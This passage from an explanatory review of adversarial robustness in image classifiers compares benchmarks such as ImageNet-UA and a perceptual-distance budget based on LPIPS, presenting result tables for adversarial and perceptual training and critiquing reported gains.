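| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, l2 training | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-50, l-infinity training | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
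| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |

The best model, DINOv2, was trained on a very large image collection, without adversarial training. Its 15.3% under l-infinity attack is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 27.7%. Kaufmann and colleagues describe UA2 as correlated with norm robustness but distinct from it. Adversarial training clearly raised the score of ResNet-50, and l2 training raised it more than l-infinity training. But ConvNeXt-V2-large reached 19.2% with no l-infinity robustness.

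Average accuracy overstates a defence's robustness, because a real attacker would choose whichever effect works. Accuracy against an attacker who can use any of the eight attacks can't exceed the figure in the last column. By that standard, DINOv2 is at most 14.2% robust, and ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness.

Some gains in the paper are also hard to interpret. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, the paper reports that a method that learns what noise to train on raises UA2 from 21.4%, the best result of norm-based training, to 51.1%. But another table gives 45.8% for an l2-trained model on the same benchmark. Unless the two tests used different settings, the true gain is about five points.

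These scores date from 2023, and newer models may do better. The attacks have also been public for years, so they count as unforeseen only if designers choose not to train or tune against them.

### A learned distance as the budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, returned to a budget but replaced the norm with LPIPS. This distance compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each of the two images:

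$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2,$$

where $\phi(x)$ lists the network's internal values for image $x$. Before the comparison, the values at each position are scaled to length 1. If one position has the values (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered image, they become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which are 0.28 apart. If the altered image gives (6, 8) instead, the scaled values are the same as the original's and the distance is zero.

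To check that LPIPS matches human vision, the researchers showed people two images for one second each and asked whether they were the same. They collected 14,000 answers on seven kinds of attack at three strengths. When LPIPS used the internal values of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Because this correlation is between averages for groups of images, it does not show that LPIPS can judge a single image, and SCOOTER found similar measures unreliable for that task.

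The researchers' strongest attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), looks for the image that maximises

$$\max_{i\ne y}(z_i-z_y)-\lambda\max\big(0,\ d(x,x')-\varepsilon\big).$$

The first term is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. The second penalises images outside the budget, and the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds an adversarial example within the budget. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) trains a model on images from a faster version of this attack.

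On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers tested PAT against five other attacks, at strengths that people found about equally noticeable:

| Training | Clean (%) | l-infinity (%) | l2 (%) | JPEG (%) | Bending (%) | Recolouring (%) | All five (%) | LPA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| l2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
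| PAT | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

PAT withstood all five attacks on 32.5% of images without training on any of those attacks, mainly because it did much better against bending and recolouring. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT model withstood four attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.4% for a model trained on all four. But its accuracy on clean images was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the other model.

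The claim of broad robustness does not hold against LPA, the researchers' own attack, which reduced the ImageNet model's accuracy to 2.4% and the best CIFAR-10 model's to 9.8%. The ImageNet model therefore classified at least 30% of the test images correctly under all five other attacks but not under LPA. PAT makes models robust to more kinds of change than norm-based training does, but not to imperceptible changes in general.

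PAT's advantage was also smaller when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on attacks that its designers had not chosen. In the original tests, PAT's average accuracy on unseen attacks was 15 points above that of the l2-trained model. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-UA, PAT scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best norm-trained model.

Another objection is that LPIPS is computed by a neural network, which an attacker can mislead. A visible change that barely affects the network's internal values would count as small, so an image whose class has changed might fall within the budget. The test would also wrongly exclude faint changes that have a large effect inside the network. The human study partly addresses this objection because it included images from LPA, which searches right up to the LPIPS limit. But LPA is designed to fool the classifier, and an attack aimed at LPIPS itself could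 find worse errors.

The problem is greater if the model being tested also measures the distance. Training could then lead the model to assign large distances to the changes that fool it, which would put them outside the budget. In the version of PAT shown in the table, the model measures its own distances during training. Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this problem in the final tests by measuring distance with a separate AlexNet.

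### What a good score would prove

| Method | Changes it covers | Check on the true class | Meaning of a good score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOOTER | Those of one attack | None | People can't tell the attack's images from real photographs |
| Bird-or-bicycle contest | Anything attackers submit | Unanimous judges for every image | Nobody found a confident error in 90 days |
| 2021 competition | Anything that stays close to the original | Majority of five people | The attack fools the target networks without spoiling the image |
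| ImageNet-UA | Eight effects at a set strength | Human study of that strength | The model is accurate on average against these effects |
| Perceptual budget | All images within an LPIPS distance | Study of how visible such changes are | The attacks found few errors among images that LPIPS rates as similar |

Only the contest could test a model against kinds of change that nobody had listed in advance, but it was limited to two classes and very clear pictures. The other two tests of models are easier to repeat, but they can miss failures outside their lists or budgets. None of these methods gives a lower bound on robustness, whereas a certificate gives one for a norm budget.

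An evaluator can get a tighter upper bound on robustness by combining attacks. The evaluator would run the ImageNet-UA attacks, LPA and an attack designed for the defence on the same images, then ask several people to name the class of each altered image that fooled the model. An image would count as robust only if no attack produced a version that fooled the model but that people still assigned to the original class. For the ImageNet model trained with PAT, LPA alone would limit the result to at most 2.4%, provided that people confirmed the classes of the images LPA produced.
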